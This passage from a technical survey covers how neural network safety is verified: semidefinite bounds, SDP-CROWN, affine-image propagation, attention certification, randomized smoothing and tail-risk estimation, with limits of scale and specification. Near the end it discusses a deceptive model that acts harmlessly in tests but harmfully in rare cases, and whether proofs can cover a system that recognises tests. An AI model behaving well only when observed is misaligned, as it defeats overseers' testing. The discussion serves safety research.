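Dathathri and colleagues avoid storing P by working only with the dual. The repaired dual bound depends on the multipliers and on the smallest eigenvalue of one large matrix. Improving the multipliers requires that eigenvalue's eigenvector, which the Lanczos algorithm can approximate using only matrix-vector products.

Multiplying the matrix by a vector doesn't require storing the matrix itself. Its large blocks are the network's weight matrices, scaled by multipliers, so the product can be computed by sending parts of the vector forwards and backwards through the layers, which machine learning software already does efficiently during training. For example, in the network whose matrix has 65,537 rows, the first layer turns 3,072 inputs into 32,768 activations. As a dense matrix, this layer would have about 100 million entries, but it is convolutional,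 meaning it applies the same small filters all over the image, so it has only 864 weights.

The solver repeats the following steps:

1. Compute an approximate eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm.
2. Hold this vector fixed and differentiate the bound with respect to the multipliers.
3. Move the multipliers a small step in the direction that lowers the bound.
4. Set any negative multipliers to zero.

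Bound propagation supplies the intermediate bounds before the first step. The inequality multipliers start at zero, where a formula gives the best values of the remaining multipliers, the κ's from the eigenvalue repair. Because the multipliers on the quadratic ReLU constraints behave differently from those on the linear constraints, the paper uses optimisers that adapt the step size for each multiplier.

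In the search for good multipliers, memory grows only in proportion to the number of activations. One vector for the network whose matrix has 65,537 rows takes half a megabyte. The final check behind each reported bound is a full eigendecomposition, which needs the whole matrix and so still takes quadratic memory and cubic time.

The experiments on convolutional networks used 500 test images for each network and ℓ∞ balls. The smaller architecture has about 10,000 activations and the larger one about 20,000. None of the training procedures tried to make verification easier. The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly, the share that survived PGD and the share that each method verified:

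| Network | ε | Correct | Survived PGD | LP | Dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

On the MNIST network, the new solver lowered the upper bound on the failure rate from 99.6% to 12.2% without changing the weights. In 2020, no interior-point solver could have solved the semidefinite program for any of these three networks.

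The gap between the share of images on which a network withstands PGD and the share the method can verify grows with network size. On CIFAR-10, the larger network withstood PGD on 11 percentage points more images than the smaller one, but the method verified about seven points fewer. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap widened further in preliminary tests on still larger networks, and conclude that scaling further requires a better formulation or a better optimiser. On small networks, their bounds were only slightly worse than those of an interior-point solver, so the relaxation was the main source of looseness there. The same comparison was not possible on the convolutional networks, and some of their gap may come from multipliers that had not yet converged.

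The method was also slow. On one graphics processor, it took up to 15 minutes per case on the small fully connected networks and up to three hours on the convolutional ones, though most cases finished earlier.

The solver accepts any quadratic objective, which linear methods can't handle directly. As a test, Dathathri and colleagues bounded the reconstruction error of a digit-generating network with about 10,000 activations. The network turns a short code into an image, and the bound covers small changes to the code. The method certified changes roughly 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could.

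### Factoring P into a thin matrix

Because P is a table of dot products, one can store the vectors instead, as the rows of a matrix U with r columns, where r is the number of coordinates in each vector and P = UUᵀ. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has 985 rows and 485,605 distinct entries. With r = 10, U has only 9,850 entries.

The two-neuron network on the ℓ∞ ball shows why so few coordinates can be enough. Its optimal vectors all lie in one plane, so they are described completely by a U with five rows and two columns, one for height and one for the sideways part.

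This form also makes the semidefinite constraint unnecessary, because UUᵀ is always positive semidefinite. But the problem in U is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum, whose value is too low to serve as an upper bound.

Chiu and Zhang avoid this problem by taking the bound from the multipliers, which a standard nonlinear solver returns together with U:

1. Choose a small r, at least 2, and solve for U.
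2. Set any negative inequality multipliers to zero and compute the smallest eigenvalue of the dual matrix.
3. If that eigenvalue is zero or only slightly negative, calculate the dual bound and stop.
4. Otherwise, add a column of zeros to U, move it a little in the direction of the eigenvector, and solve again.

The fourth step works because adding a dimension can allow an escape from a local optimum. When moving the vectors within a plane cannot improve the objective, moving them out of the plane may improve it, and the eigenvector gives the direction.

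In the experiments, an r of at most 10 was enough to bring the gap between the primal and dual values down to 10⁻⁸. A guarantee for every case requires r to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of neurons, and counterexamples exist for slightly smaller values. The theory also assumes that no neuron's input is exactly zero at the solution. If one is, the solver may get stuck, but its dual bound remains valid.

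On a laptop, the method took about five to ten times as long as the tightest LP relaxation. Its running time still grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues later tried the version with intermediate bounds on nine networks, and it was practical only on the smallest.

Factorisation can be riskier with tighter relaxations. *(DNN)²* (2026) uses r = 2 for the relaxation that replaces the completely positive program and also forbids negative entries. A solution to this relaxation can have many valid sets of multipliers. The solver returns only one, which may fail to prove that the solution is globally optimal even when it is.

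### Deriving SDP-CROWN

In SDP-CROWN, Chiu and colleagues solve the dual of a small SDP analytically and insert the resulting formula into bound propagation, so they don't have to run a semidefinite solver.

Bound propagation works backwards from the margin. At each layer, the quantity to bound is a weighted sum of activations, cᵀReLU(y), where y lists the inputs to that layer's ReLUs. The method replaces this sum with a linear upper bound gᵀy + h, writes y in terms of the previous layer's activations and repeats. The result is a linear function of the network's input, whose maximum over a ball is easy to compute. The slopes g and the offset h usually come from bounding each ReLU separately.

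SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and looks for a smaller offset. Suppose y lies in a ball with centre ŷ and radius R. A valid offset must be at least as large as cᵀReLU(y) − gᵀy everywhere in this ball. One can derive such an offset in four steps:

1. Write each yᵢ as uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ = max(0, yᵢ) and vᵢ = max(0, −yᵢ). At least one of them is zero. The expression to bound becomes the sum of (cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ.
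2. Choose a multiplier λ > 0 and add (λ/2)(R² − ‖y − ŷ‖²). This term is never negative in the ball, so adding it can only raise the maximum.
3. Each neuron now has its own parabola. If it is on, the terms in uᵢ are (cᵢ − gᵢ + λŷᵢ)uᵢ − (λ/2)uᵢ². If it is off, the terms in vᵢ are (gᵢ − λŷᵢ)vᵢ − (λ/2)vᵢ².
4. Let mᵢ be the largest of cᵢ − gᵢ + λŷᵢ, gᵢ − λŷᵢ and 0. The higher of the two peaks is then mᵢ²/(2λ).

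Adding up the peaks and the remaining constants gives

h = ½ (λ(R² − ‖ŷ‖²) + ‖m‖²/λ).

The paper derives the same formula from a relaxation that gives each neuron a 3 × 3 positive semidefinite matrix of the products of 1, uᵢ and vᵢ. The dual has several multipliers, but all except λ can be optimized in closed form. Every positive λ gives a valid offset, so gradient descent can adjust λ without invalidating the bound, as long as λ stays positive. For a layer of n neurons, SDP-CROWN adds one unknown, while a full semidefinite program needs about n².

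If the ball's centre is zero, the best choice is λ = ‖m‖/R, and the offset becomes R times the Euclidean length of m. Treating the neurons separately gives an offset of R times the sum of the entries of m. This sum is at most √n times the length, with equality when all n entries are equal. For other centres, no such formula compares the two offsets, but the new one was consistently smaller in the experiments.

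The two-neuron network shows the effect on an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around zero. The inputs to its ReLUs, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, lie in a disc of radius 1.414ρ. Both slopes are ½, so gᵀy = x₁ and m = (½, ½), which has length 0.707:

| Source of the offset | Linear upper bound on z₁ + z₂ | Largest value on the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons, ranges from the enclosing square | x₁ + 2ρ | 3ρ |
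| Separate neurons, ranges from the ball | x₁ + 1.414ρ | 2.414ρ |
| SDP-CROWN | x₁ + ρ | 2ρ (exact) |

Better ranges account for part of the improvement. The rest comes from coupling the two neurons. (The paper's own example is less convincing. It lowers a bound from 2 to 1.414, but the 2 comes from interval arithmetic. With ranges computed from the ball, separate neurons also give 1.414.)

In deeper layers the ball has to contain every value the layer can take. Its centre is the value at the clean image. A ReLU never moves two points further apart, so the radius is at most ρ times the product of the norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer. (The paper prints the centre without the ReLUs of earlier layers, which is correct only if those ReLUs are on at the clean image.)

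If these norms are large, the balls quickly become too big to be useful. A ball also fits poorly when a layer stretches some directions much more than others. The paper also derives an extension that combines ellipsoids with the separate ranges of the neurons.

The method is designed for ℓ2 balls. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε on MNIST has a radius of 28ε, so its surface is far outside the allowed set in most directions.

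### Results on 200 images per network

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images that survived PGD, which is an upper bound on verified accuracy, and the shares that three approaches verified. The branching column shows the best result from three verifiers that split neurons into cases for up to 300 seconds per image. The norm product limits how far the margin can rise by multiplying ρ by the norms of the weight matrices. Neuron counts include inputs and outputs.

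| Network | Neurons | PGD ceiling | SDP-CROWN | Branching | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 55.5% | 49% (12 s) | 20% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% | 33% |
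| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 36% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 7,934 | 52.5% | 43.5% (9 s) | 18% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 50.5% | 46% (25 s) | 31.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% | 47.5% |

On the largest network, SDP-CROWN verified 127 of the 200 images (63.5%) at 73 seconds each and left 18 undecided. Ordinary bound propagation with tuned slopes verified 2.5%. The experiment ran on one graphics processor with 32 GB of memory, although a matrix P for this network would take 34 GB.

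On the smallest network, the full semidefinite program did much better than SDP-CROWN. The factored version by Chiu and Zhang verified 53% of the images, one percentage point below the ceiling, in about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%, fewer than even the branching verifiers. The full program keeps information in P about how particular neurons depend on one another. SDP-CROWN loses most of this information because it describes each layer's possible values with a single ball.

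The perturbations were small on the largest network. Its radius was 8/255 for the whole image, and a perturbation of that size spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values changes each one by about a seventh of one brightness level out of 255. The other CIFAR-10 networks had a radius of 24/255. On MNIST, the radius was 1.0 for the fully connected network and 0.3 for the other two.

The results also depend on how the networks were prepared. Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine to have a small Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. They first trained each network normally, then trained a new copy to imitate its outputs while keeping the norms of the weight matrices small. Small norms keep the balls in the deeper layers small and also help the norm product, which verified 77% of the images on the large MNIST network in about one second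 total. SDP-CROWN verified 2.5 percentage points more there and 16 more on the largest CIFAR-10 network.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that SDP-CROWN would work on an ordinary network of the same size. The retrained networks also misclassify many clean images. The three MNIST networks classified 79% to 89.5% of clean images correctly, while the MNIST networks that Dathathri and colleagues verified without such retraining reached 92.8% to 99.1%. The fully connected network misclassifies 21% of clean images, so no certificate could bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 21%.

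## How large a network the method can handle, and what is used beyond it

### The size record

As of November 2026, the largest network with a published SDP-based bound appears to be the CIFAR-10 classifier on which Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN, with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightened the bound on this network, raising its verified accuracy from 63.5% to 66.5%, and to 70.5% with branching. The network misclassifies 27.5% of the images either unperturbed or under a PGD attack, so its robust error on this sample lies between 27.5% and 29.5%.

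This record depends on retraining that kept the norms of the weight matrices small. The largest network without such retraining is probably the one Dathathri and colleagues tested, which has about 20,000 activations. They left most of the images unverified.

Of the datasets Boyer and colleagues tested, CIFAR-100 has the most classes, and they certified 12.1% of 1,000 images from it. They give ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand or more classes, as a reason for wanting faster methods, but they don't test on it.

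Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters, or 400,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, is too large for the full semidefinite program. GPT-2 small applies its feed-forward layers separately to each token (a word or part of a word), so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 3.7 million activations in those layers. One dense copy of P would take up about 110 terabytes.

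Faster solvers and more memory would let the method handle larger networks, but they would not remove the other obstacles, which are loose bounds in deep networks, the mathematics of attention, the nature of text and the lack of a formula for harm.

### What affine-image propagation adds

SDP-CROWN describes the possible values of each layer with a ball, or with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. This works badly when neurons are strongly correlated. Suppose two neurons receive

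y₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂,

and the input lies in the unit disc. The two values never differ by more than 0.2, so the possible pairs fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal. The smallest aligned ellipse around it is a circle of radius 1.41, which also contains pairs that differ by 2. If the next layer subtracts one ReLU from the other, the circle makes the network look far more sensitive than it is.

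The new method keeps the tilted ellipse by storing the set as all values Wx + b with x in the previous layer's ellipsoid, which preserves the correlations in the weight matrix W. The dual of the resulting relaxation requires a large dense matrix to be positive semidefinite. Testing this directly would be too slow, so the method checks that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which is sufficient for a symmetric matrix to be positive semidefinite. Tunable scale factors make this condition less strict. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if some filter covers both, so most entries are zero and the row sums are quick to compute.

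The method also tunes the slopes of the linear bounds, which SDP-CROWN inherits from ordinary bound propagation. The table gives the share of test images that each approach verified on the CIFAR-10 record network and on five smaller networks trained without limits on their norms. All perturbation sets are ℓ2 balls, and the last column is the better of two earlier branching verifiers:

| Network and radius | PGD ceiling | Affine-image with branching | Affine-image | SDP-CROWN | Earlier branching |
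|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, record network, 8/255 | 72.5% | 70.5% | 66.5% | 63.5% | 6% |
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 86.5% | 69% | 42% | 30.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 33% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% | 39.5% | 9% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second adversarial network, 32/255 | 53% | 42% | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |

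On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the robust error of the sample lies between 1.5% and 3.5%, a narrow interval for a network not trained for verification. However, the radius is small: a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by less than 1% of the range from black to white. The five smaller networks have at most about 9,300 neurons, so the method's success on them doesn't extend the record for network size.

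### Depth

Boyer and colleagues say the relaxation gets looser as networks get deeper, and the looseness can compound. If each layer made the range of possible values 10% too wide, the range would be about twice its true width after 7 layers and about 14,000 times after 100.

Affine-image propagation slows this growth but doesn't stop it. It applies each weight matrix exactly, but to a set that already contains the errors of earlier layers. In the experiments on networks without norm limits, which have just four layers, Chiu and colleagues used the tilted ellipsoid only for the first layer. Branching can recover some of the lost precision, but deeper networks have more neurons to split.

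### Attention and normalization

The activation program works because quadratic constraints describe a ReLU exactly. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use attention. An attention head updates the vector of one token, called the query, using the vectors of the tokens it reads, called the keys. It computes a score for each key and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

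sⱼ = xᵀMxⱼ and aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ).

Here x is the query's vector, xⱼ is the vector of key j, and M is a learned weight matrix. The formula for aⱼ is the softmax. The head's output is the average of the vectors Nxⱼ, weighted by aⱼ, where N is another learned matrix.

The score multiplies two inputs, so it fits into a table of pairwise products. The exponential and GELU, the smooth activation that GPT-2 uses in place of the ReLU, do not fit because no finite set of polynomial constraints describes either function exactly.

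Layer normalization can be described exactly with quadratic equations, though their relaxation may be loose. It subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation s, which is computed with a small constant added under the square root. If s is treated as an extra unknown, one equation defines s² and others set s times each output equal to the corresponding centred input.

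*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) handles the softmax by adding exponential cone constraints, which are also convex, to the semidefinite program. These express "a is at least exp(t)" exactly. The upper bound on a is the straight line joining the values of exp(t) at the ends of t's range. This line exceeds exp(t) by at most 0.5% of the largest weight if t can vary by 0.2, and by at most 0.125% if t can vary by 0.1.

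Halving the perturbation therefore divides this error by about four, and Ataei proves that the error of the whole bound shrinks at the same rate. The output's true range only halves, so the bound's error relative to that range gets smaller as the perturbation shrinks. The relative error of interval bounds doesn't shrink like this, because their error falls only in proportion to the perturbation.

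Ataei also finds that the worst case is hard to compute because a varying query is multiplied by a varying key, not because of the softmax. If the scores could vary freely within intervals, sorting would find the worst case. When the query and key each vary within a box, two tokens are enough to encode MAXCUT, so the problem is NP-hard. Once the score can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method, including a better relaxation, can always come within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP.

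If the query is fixed, the exact answer is easy to compute. Let hⱼ be the contribution of key j to the quantity of interest. The weighted average reaches a level λ exactly when

Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0.

Each term now depends on one key, so one can maximise the terms separately and search for the largest λ at which the sum is still non-negative. The same approach also works when word substitutions come from a list. A 20-word sentence with ten candidates for each word has 10²⁰ versions, but testing one value of λ for each candidate query requires computing only about 200 terms.

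Ataei tested the bounds on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. They were tighter than those from bound propagation on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Each test covers a single head and perturbs its inputs after normalization. The tests don't bound the output of the full model, which has twelve blocks of twelve heads with feed-forward layers in between.

Linear bounds have been applied to complete transformers, but only small ones. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tested three MNIST classifiers with attention layers. One type of softmax bound certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and combining four types raised this only to 2,628. The paper also verified a transformer that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It classified 74% of its test sentences correctly, so no certificate could bring the bound on its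 failure rate below 26%.

### Text inputs

Words are discrete, so they cannot be changed slightly the way pixels can. The usual substitute is a ball around the vectors that represent the words. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that a certificate for such a ball rules out any attack that swaps in synonyms whose vectors lie within it.

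Most points in the region don't correspond to any word, and including them loosens the bound. The region also leaves out most ways of rewriting a request, such as reordering it, translating it or adding a paragraph of context, because these change many tokens or the length of the text.

A list of substitutions avoids the meaningless points, but the exact method for lists covers only one attention head, and after the first block each token's vector depends on many words at once. Covering every possible 20-token prompt for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, would mean covering about 10⁹⁴ prompts.

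### Failures without a formula

For a classifier, failure is a linear condition on the last layer. A similar condition can describe a language model's choice of next token, but whether advice is harmful depends on the whole answer. For example, whether a dose is dangerous depends on the drug, the reader and the rest of the answer. The model also generates its answer one token at a time and takes each token back as input, so the semidefinite program would need a copy of the network for every token.

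A second network could act as the judge. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls such a judge a catastrophe detector and treats the model and the detector as one larger network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe. A verifier could in principle bound that output, but the certificate would prove only that the detector never outputs 1, and would not cover any harm the detector misses. The Center says it doesn't yet know how to build a detector that catches enough catastrophes and still permits a useful model.

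### Other methods and what they guarantee

An evaluator whose network is too large for a semidefinite bound has three main alternatives, two of which give weaker guarantees:

| Method | What it provides | Scale or latest result |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-based bounds | A certain bound on the worst case | 65,000 neurons |
| Bound propagation with branching | A certain bound, exact if the search finishes | Millions of neurons for the bounds alone |
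| Randomized smoothing | A guarantee for a noise-averaged classifier, with high probability | ImageNet classifiers |
| Tail-risk estimation | An estimate with no guarantee | Not yet better than careful sampling |

Bound propagation with branching is the standard choice for ℓ∞ balls. The program α,β-CROWN, which uses it, won the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The winning version includes a technique from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) that removes parts of the input set that are already verified.

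The two-neuron network shows how this works. At ε = 0.4, linear bounds limit the margin to x₁ − 0.2. The margin can therefore be positive only where x₁ is above 0.2, and the rest of the square needs no further attention. In the remaining part, each ReLU's input ranges from −0.2 to 0.8 instead of from −0.8 to 0.8. Drawing the upper lines again gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.32 ≤ 0.96,

so the margin is at most −0.04. The linear program alone gave +0.2, and the semidefinite program gave −0.034. Clipping has certified the network without a semidefinite solver or a single split.

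In larger problems, each split adds another linear constraint that clipping can use. Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer subproblems with clipping. Their routine for tightening ranges took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear solver that they stopped after ten iterations. Clipping can delay the point at which there are too many cases to handle, although the number of cases still grows exponentially.

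Randomized smoothing needs no description of the network's interior, only its answers to noisy copies of the input. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and p a lower confidence limit on the probability of the most common answer. Moving the input by a distance R can lower the probability to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer remains the most common one while this stays above one half, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 0.64. The 2019 paper *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a network with about 25 million parameters.

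The certificate applies to the noise-averaged classifier, not the original network, so anyone relying on it has to deploy the averaged version. This requires running the network many times per input, and the noise usually lowers ordinary accuracy. At this image size, a perturbation of radius 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by about a third of one brightness level. Gaussian noise has no direct counterpart for words.

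*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with bound propagation. The method estimates each hidden neuron's range from random inputs, then computes linear bounds as usual. With a stated confidence of at least 99%, it certifies perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by worst-case verifiers.

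That confidence deserves caution when an attacker chooses the input. After sampling 4,603 random inputs, one can be 99% confident that at most one input in a thousand produces a value above the largest seen. But for a neuron that adds or subtracts 784 pixels, each varying uniformly between −ε and ε, the largest of 4,603 sampled values is typically about 60ε, while an attacker can reach 784ε. Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory to limit how far the true extreme can lie beyond the sample, but it is doubtful that this works when the true extreme is thirteen times the sampled maximum.

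### Estimating tail risk

The Alignment Research Center gives up proof so that it can study failures too rare to find by sampling. It looks in the network's structure for evidence about the probability that an input from a given distribution leads to a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical sample would be likely to contain such an event, but each feature is active often enough to measure individually.

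One version of the method models each layer's activations as a Gaussian distribution with the correct mean and covariance, and passes it on to the next layer. This is easy to try on the two-neuron network with independent Gaussian inputs of standard deviation 0.2:

1. The inputs to the two ReLUs are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.283.
2. Each ReLU's output has mean 0.113 and variance 0.0273.
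3. Treated as Gaussian, z₁ + z₂ has mean 0.226 and standard deviation 0.234.
4. The network fails when the sum reaches 1, which is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. The estimated probability is 0.046%.

The true value is 0.64%, so the estimate is 14 times too low. A ReLU's output has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian with the same variance, and the failures are in that tail. The semidefinite methods gave 4.4% or more for the same problem, which is too high but is a valid upper bound.

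Another version describes activations as sums of independent features, which can represent rare events better. However, it learns the features by minimising an average error, and a feature that matters only in a catastrophe contributes almost nothing to that average. The Center calls the choice of a better error measure a major open question. It also reports that its methods have not yet beaten importance sampling, which samples suspicious inputs more often and corrects for this when counting failures.

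Rough estimates could still help distinguish a harmless model from a deceptive one that behaves harmlessly during tests. The deceptive model might act harmfully only once in a trillion cases, far too rarely for testers to notice. The Center argues that the deceptive model's estimated probability of catastrophe would still be much higher than the harmless model's, because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident.

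### Whether to pursue proof for advanced AI

The argument for proof is that good average performance is not enough if a powerful system can quickly do irreversible harm. Testers can only train away the failures they find. A sound proof also covers inputs that nobody tried, and it holds whether or not the system can recognise a test.

Network size is the most obvious objection to the method, and the numbers in this section support it. Proponents can answer that developers can train a network to be easy to verify and choose a simple property that it satisfies by a wide margin. The record network is evidence that this works, since limiting the norms made 65,000 neurons manageable. However, the norm-limited MNIST networks misclassify many more clean images than ordinary ones do, and a developer of a commercial language model is unlikely to accept a comparable loss of accuracy.

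Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI", including Dalrymple, who co-authored the experiment with concentric spheres, avoid part of the size problem by changing what has to be proved. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof can be about a plan or control program that a large AI system has written, so nobody has to verify the large system itself. Such a proof may be very hard to find but can be easy to check, as the dual bound is.

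The weak point is then the model of the world. A proof that a drone stays inside a fence needs a model of the drone, the wind and the fence, which engineers can write down and test. A proof that medical advice never harms a reader would need a model of the reader's body and what the reader does next. One proposal is to use a slow but trusted system as the specification, since the deployed system wouldn't have to run it. But any mistake in the trusted system then becomes part of the specification, and a verifier may have to run the trusted system far more often than training would.

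A formal verifier rejects a whole region if it contains even one bad input, however rare. Marzari and colleagues object to this, much as Mangal and colleagues did. The objection is weak if the AI system is itself searching for such an input, because it then acts like an attacker rather than random noise.

Relaxations may also be useful without a proof, as a stronger adversary to train against. For advanced AI, this is called relaxed adversarial training. The adversary can propose descriptions of an input or internal states of the model instead of a complete input. The Alignment Research Center expects its probability estimates to serve this purpose. The hard part is limiting the adversary's power, because an adversary that can set internal states freely can make any model fail.

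Proof seems most justified for components, such as controllers, that have a few numerical inputs and a clear safety condition. For a complete language model, the lack of an adequate specification is a more basic problem than computing power. Even an exact solver would need a set of inputs and a definition of harm, and nobody has written down an adequate version of either.
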